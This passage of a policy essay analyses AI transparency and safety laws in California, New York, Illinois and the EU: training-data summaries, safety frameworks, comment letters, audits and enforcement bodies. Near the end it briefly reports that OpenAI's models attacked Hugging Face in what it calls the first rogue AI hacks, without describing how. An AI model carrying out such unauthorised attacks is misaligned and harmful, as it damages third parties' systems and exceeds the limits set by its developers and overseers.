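The threshold gives the reader the most names, and anyone can check whether the file of domains is there. But it can miss important sources that make up a small share of the dataset. Seven million books, at an assumed 100,000 tokens each, contain 0.7 trillion tokens. That is nearly 5 per cent of a 15-trillion-token dataset but only 2.3 per cent of a 30-trillion-token one, so a developer could drop a huge library from the list by collecting more web pages. Also requiring developers to name any source above a fixed size, such as 100 billion tokens, would prevent this.

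The comply-or-explain version hides the names but reveals that the developer used books, and roughly how many. It also reveals the mix of sources, which the Commission chose to protect. The purpose test produces the worst answer of the three because it rewards over-reporting. Shen and colleagues describe the same problem in food labelling, where companies listed sesame more often after disclosure became compulsory because over-reporting carried little risk of a penalty. The drafter could require the developer to also identify sites it had not used.

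I would start with the threshold and require an explanation for anything missing.

### The case for leaving terms open

A precise form covers only what its drafters thought of. The EU's size bands were already out of date for the largest models when the bands were published, and the American bank form limits what a careful bank can disclose. Companies can also complete a form without thinking about its purpose, while an open duty lets a conscientious developer explain what matters most about its system.

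Some important information does not fit into fields. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argued that the California and EU laws reveal something about the composition of datasets but not the practices, standards and reasoning behind them. Martino Lena made a similar point about safety, where developers have to decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing. She proposed a public taxonomy of these choices, which would make developers disclose their decisions without telling them what to decide.

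Precision can also make a disclosure rule harder to defend, since it strengthens legal claims like xAI's and gives companies more reason to lobby against the rule.

Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards suggests that these arguments are stronger for safety frameworks than for training data. A fixed list of safeguards could soon be wrong, but an open term in a training-data law mostly lets companies choose how little to reveal.

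### What precise wording cannot fix

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps that can make a disclosure law fail. A specification gap exists when the required information does not serve the law's aim. An enforcement gap exists when nobody makes companies publish the information or checks that it is true. An impact gap exists when accurate information changes nothing. Better drafting mainly closes the specification gap.

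Their example of weak enforcement is the American nutrition label, whose fields are far more precise than AB 2013's. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Federal agencies later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

Training data are harder to check than vitamins, because nobody can confirm a developer's token count from the finished model, and a model may have trained on a book without ever repeating it. Shen and colleagues therefore advise legislators not to require facts that nobody can verify unless they also create a way to verify them. Website owners can check a list of web domains fairly well by comparing it with their server records, which show visits from crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot. A visit does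 not prove that OpenAI trained on the page, but thousands of visits to a site missing from the list would justify an inquiry.

Even a complete and truthful list may not change what customers buy. If every capable model trained on much the same web pages, a customer who objects has no alternative. Few customers would read the list anyway, so Shen and colleagues suggest writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits who can interpret them. AI Accountability Lab already interprets the summaries by turning them into grades.

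### California's rewrite of its AI-content law

Legislators can also correct a disclosure law after they see how it works. The California AI Transparency Act requires developers to help people recognise AI-generated images, video and audio. Weeks after it took effect, the state replaced much of it with SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

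The original act required a free "AI detection tool". SB 1000 instead requires a "disclosure verification tool", which doesn't have to detect "minor modifications" such as cropping and resizing. Developers must still embed a hidden marker in the content, but it must now work with their own tool and be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The legislature also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label and extended the act to systems with fewer than a million users.

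SB 1000 contains some unusually exact deadlines, so nobody has to decide what a word like "promptly" means. If a developer learns that a licensee has altered the developer's system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it.

The rewrite shows that California can replace unsatisfactory wording before companies have had years to get used to it. It is not evidence that legislators will raise a low standard of disclosure, because a few weeks is too short for such a standard to form, and Morrison Foerster does not attribute the changes to minimal compliance. Many companies that had already complied will have to revisit their arrangements. If legislators did this often, companies would have a reason to wait before investing in compliance.

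SB 1000 also requires the hidden markers to comply with, or be interoperable with, widely recognised industry standards. This lets the technical requirements develop without another bill, and it lets companies that take part in the standards bodies influence what the law requires of them.

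## What can a regulator do after the first disclosures appear?

California needed a new bill to fix its AI-content law, but a regulator can often raise the standard of disclosure without new legislation. It can explain what a vague term means, comment on what companies have published, inspect what they withheld, rely on outside auditors or seek a penalty. Most of these steps work better early, because companies take each month without an objection as a sign that their disclosures are acceptable.

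### What a year of silence tells a company

How much a company should read into silence depends on how likely the regulator was to speak up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer publishes a thin summary and sees a 50 per cent chance that officials consider it inadequate. If officials who consider a summary inadequate act within a year with probability *q*, then after a quiet year the developer should lower its 50 per cent to:

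*(1 − q) ÷ (2 − q)*

With an active regulator (*q* = 80 per cent), the developer's estimate drops to 17 per cent, and the chance of official action in the coming year falls from 40 per cent to about 13 per cent. With an inactive regulator (*q* = 20 per cent), the developer learns almost nothing from a year without action. Its estimate falls only to 44 per cent, but the chance of action was already only 10 per cent and is now 9 per cent.

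An agency known for enforcement badly damages that reputation if it ignores a weak first filing. An agency without such a reputation has less to lose, but companies have little reason to fear it until it shows that it reads the filings.

Delay also makes a lenient reading harder to correct. Companies that have followed it for years can fairly ask for time to change, as websites in France did when the privacy regulator withdrew its advice on cookies. By the time the regulator acts, the companies' lawyers will have reused the same disclosure text for other products and in other states.

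### Guidance and published examples

Guidance before the deadline is the mildest tool, and it reaches companies before they have published disclosures to defend. California had fifteen months between the signing of AB 2013 and the first deadline. The act doesn't assign any agency to interpret it, but the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can publish legal advisories and issued two on AI in January 2025. If he advised that "trillions of tokens" is too wide a range, the advice would not bind a court, but it would stop later companies from treating OpenAI's answer as the accepted one.

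Guidance can also be too weak or wrong. Britain's Home Office strengthened its advice on modern slavery statements in 2017, but the statements did not generally improve the next year. The French cookie advice itself endorsed a low standard.

Once companies have filed, officials can cite real disclosures as examples. In its thematic reviews, staff at Britain's Financial Reporting Council pick one topic, read a sample of annual reports and publish what they find. In a 2022 review of climate reporting by 25 large listed companies, the council asked for more specific disclosures, among other improvements. The council quotes good passages and names the company, but it usually describes poor practice without naming anyone. It has sometimes told companies in advance that it would examine a topic in their next report, which gives them a reason to improve that disclosure before publication.

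When a regulator names a good example, lawyers no longer have to work out from a vague term what an adequate disclosure looks like. The example also changes which company others copy. AI developers' lawyers now look to OpenAI and Anthropic because those companies are prominent. If an official praised a fuller summary from a small developer, lawyers could no longer assume that the most famous filing was the safest to copy. Private graders such as the AI Accountability Lab already identify the better summaries, but companies can't learn from those grades what the authorities will accept.

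If a regulator praises a paragraph in one company's disclosure, other companies may copy it as boilerplate. The regulator can reduce this risk by praising the facts the company gave instead of its phrasing, since a competitor cannot copy another company's dates or list of sources.

### When one company gets a letter

A comment letter is a regulator's written request that a company explain or improve a disclosure it has already filed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to review every listed company at least once every three years. When its staff find a passage unclear or incomplete, they write to the company, which defends the text, amends it or promises to improve it in future filings. Since 2005, the SEC has published these exchanges after each review ends, so competitors and their lawyers can read them.

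*The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Brown, Tian and Tucker, 2018) provides the best evidence that such letters affect other companies. It measures how much companies that had received no letter changed the section of their annual reports on their main risks from one year to the next. This section resembles an AI safety framework in that the rules set the subject and leave the wording to the company.

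These companies made larger changes when the SEC had commented on the risk section of the industry's leader, a close rival or many companies in the industry. A regulator with few staff could therefore have more effect by writing to the company that others watch.

Caution is warranted because the SEC does not send letters to companies at random, and a collapse in oil prices, for example, could prompt both more letters and more rewriting. The amount of rewriting is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a company can change many words without telling investors anything new.

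Research on boilerplate gives more reason to doubt that public comment letters make disclosures more specific. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, examined American annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The reports grew longer, more repetitive and less specific, and risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for most of the added length. The SEC published its comment letters for about half of that period, but the trend did not reverse.

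*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) found that courts and SEC staff were less likely to fault risk sections that were longer and contained more boilerplate. When SEC staff send a letter to a competitor, a company's lawyer who wants to avoid criticism may respond by adding standard paragraphs. That response would fit both the spillover study and the studies of boilerplate.

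The wording of a regulator's letter to a company probably matters. A company can answer a request for "more detail" with more text. The regulator could instead ask Anthropic for the date of first use missing from its AB 2013 filing, and ask OpenAI for a lower and an upper bound in place of "trillions". Anyone could then check whether each company had answered.

A regulator's criticism of one developer's filing can influence other developers only if it is public. If officials raise a problem in private, that developer may improve its filing, but its competitors will still see only the original, which the regulator will appear to have accepted.

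### Asking for what the public cannot see

A comment letter is less useful when a company says the missing detail is secret, because the regulator then needs to see the unpublished version. Securities law has a workable model for this. Since 2019, American companies have been able to black out sensitive terms in many of the contracts they file without first going through a slow approval process, but they know that SEC staff can demand the full copy and a justification.

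SB 53 has half of this arrangement, since it requires developers to keep the unredacted text. New York attaches similar conditions, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as "justification and recordkeeping requirements". These conditions have little effect unless an official checks. AB 2013 has no redaction clause, so California would have to ask for withheld information through an ordinary investigation.

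States could also share the confidential safety reports they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a platform that financial regulators already use. A state could then notice if a developer had described the same risk differently to another state.

### Independent audits

Unlike a reader of public documents, an auditor can check whether the company behaves as it says. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explained in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require audits of large frontier developers. The annual requirement starts in 2028, by which time California's safety frameworks will be two years old and companies will have settled into a format.

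California chose a voluntary system for AI auditing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

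SB 813 is a "voluntary flexible framework", according to its sponsor's announcement (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), although StateScoop referred to "new audit requirements". California's Government Operations Agency will run the framework from 1 January 2027. The agency will set requirements for the verifiers' expertise and methods and convene working groups to help identify safety standards.

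The announcement also called SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation. But *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

A voluntary scheme will mostly attract developers that expect to pass. It could still raise the standard if business customers or insurers began to ask for a verifier's report, much as investors pressed British companies for better slavery statements. If developers' staff dominate the working groups, the companies' existing practice could become the official safety standard without any court or legislature examining it.

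California's SB 1119, signed the same week, makes independent child-safety audits compulsory for companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Those auditors can check specific duties set by the law, including default limits on how long a child can chat. But an auditor of a safety framework has to work mainly from the developer's own promises, so a company that has promised only "appropriate" safeguards will easily pass.

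Auditors can also be too lenient with the companies that pay them, and PwC's favourable report on Facebook's privacy controls is a cautionary example. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the evaluator's job and its pitfalls.

### Penalties

A fine is the hardest tool to ignore, but it is difficult for a regulator to start with one because the company can object that the rule's vague wording gave it no fair warning. The regulator can answer that objection in advance by issuing guidance, a public letter, or an order with a deadline like the one in the French cookie decisions.

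Under SB 53, a finding of violation would probably matter more to a large developer than the penalty. An official ruling that a leading company's framework had too little detail would give every other developer's lawyers an example to compare their own framework against. A settlement that didn't explain what was wrong would give them much less guidance, even if the payment were larger.

### Who holds these powers over AI developers?

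New York has made the most visible preparations. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 10 November, the office opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

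Large developers must pay for the state's oversight, so DIGIT should depend less on the annual budget than an ordinary agency does. It can impose some penalties itself, while James's office brings the lawsuits. DIGIT can also write rules, so it could define what counts as describing a safety practice "in detail" without waiting for a court.

DIGIT may also get technical help. Governor Kathy Hochul has announced a state research centre at Binghamton University to test powerful AI systems. It will use the state's shared computing project, Empire AI, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, adds that the centre will help DIGIT review the safety frameworks companies submit and that the state hopes to bring together more than 80 researchers.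 If that happens, New York will have people whose job is to read and compare the frameworks. The SEC's staff read and compare disclosures this way to decide which passages to write to companies about.

California's powers are more divided. The attorney general enforces SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of safety incidents from companies and the public, and the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law (California Governor's Office, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services also sees developers' confidential risk summaries, so it will know better than any outsider how thin the public documents are. But it cannot sue, and the law does not require it to grade frameworks.

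The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a developer and test its models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models. The office may open a "structured dialogue" with a company before making a formal demand. This could fix a weak summary quickly, but other developers would learn nothing from it unless the office published the outcome. Four months after gaining the power to fine, the Commission appears to have announced no fines over training summaries, even though the AI Accountability Lab gave OpenAI and Anthropic poor grades.

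| Body | Main power over disclosures | Public steps by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Sues under SB 53 and general consumer law | Subpoena to OpenAI and a suit under older laws; apparently no action over a thin summary or framework |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and confidential risk summaries | Annual public reports on incidents due from 2027 |
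| California Department of Technology | Recommends updates to SB 53 | Annual recommendations due from 2027 |
| California Government Operations Agency | Runs the voluntary verification scheme | Scheme starts in January 2027 |
| New York DIGIT | Writes rules, registers developers, imposes some penalties | Registration open since 10 November |
| New York Attorney General | Sues for up to $1 million, then $3 million | Enforcement unit announced on 17 November |
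| Illinois | Requires annual independent audits | Audit duty starts in 2028 |
| EU AI Office | Demands documents and tests models; the Commission can fine | Template and code of practice published in 2025 |

The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, so neither state could enforce them. California's laws had applied for eleven months, so its silence on the first summaries and frameworks is more informative.

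### How detailed should a safety framework be?

The fullest attempt to guide California's officials is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on 10 November 2026. It presents SB 53 as a bargain. The state trusts developers, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. The paper's title comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles for the state before it passed the law.

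Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in safety frameworks among California's early implementation choices, which they expect to determine how the state manages AI risks "for years to come". They also see SB 53 as a way out of the dilemma between legislating too early, which may lock in bad rules, and waiting, which may leave the public exposed. In their view, the law should first produce evidence about the risks and which safeguards work.

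Given that purpose, a framework is not detailed enough if an official with full access to the company could not tell whether the company had followed it. By this standard, "We apply appropriate mitigations" is too vague, but a commitment to run named tests before any large internal deployment is sufficient, even if the results stay confidential. The standard does not require long documents and leaves developers free to choose their methods, but it would expose companies to more accusations of broken promises. California could offset this by treating a prompt, public correction more leniently than a vague framework.

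Others put more weight on trust than on verification. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The two positions are compatible if officials ask for checkable statements without dictating what those statements must promise.

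Several people who worked on the Carnegie report have since changed jobs. Michael Chen, a co-writer, is now at California's Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another co-writer, is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. They moved after finishing their work on the report, and experts in a small field have few employers to choose from. But people who move between think tanks, developers and regulators could carry ideas about adequate disclosure with them, much as lawyers who became judges did in Edelman's account.

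### OpenAI's call for a stricter law

The clearest case of a leading developer trying to raise the legal minimum came in August 2026. In the month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote on LinkedIn that California should strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as saying it wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

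Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the attack a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The proposal could also help OpenAI commercially. The company was already tightening its own controls, which it said came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legal duty would impose similar costs on its competitors. This could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, according to Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in control systems for AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI used the same reasoning in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules. It told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot".

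Kimura accepted that the safeguards might be necessary as well. The strength of the objection depends on whom the duty would cover. If new duties applied only to the developers that SB 53 already classes as large, a small start-up would not be covered. The objection is stronger for a well-funded newcomer that trains a frontier model before it earns much.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act (AB 1), introduced on 7 December, would reach such companies because it would define a large developer by spending of more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of by revenue. According to Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), large developers would have to accept evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside the company. This would keep companies from choosing their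 own auditors. Developers would also have to report safety incidents within 24 hours, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information about an incident.

The new threshold would cover competitors that SB 53 does not, but a company that spends $100 million a year on research can afford to write a report and answer an evaluator's questions. Continuous monitoring of every training run, which OpenAI proposed, could cost far more.

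OpenAI favoured a stricter disclosure rule where it was already paying for the safeguards, but it lobbied against copyright transparency, which could help people sue it. Legislators can expect leading developers to support higher standards for safety practices more readily than for training data, and should ask others what a good training-data summary contains.
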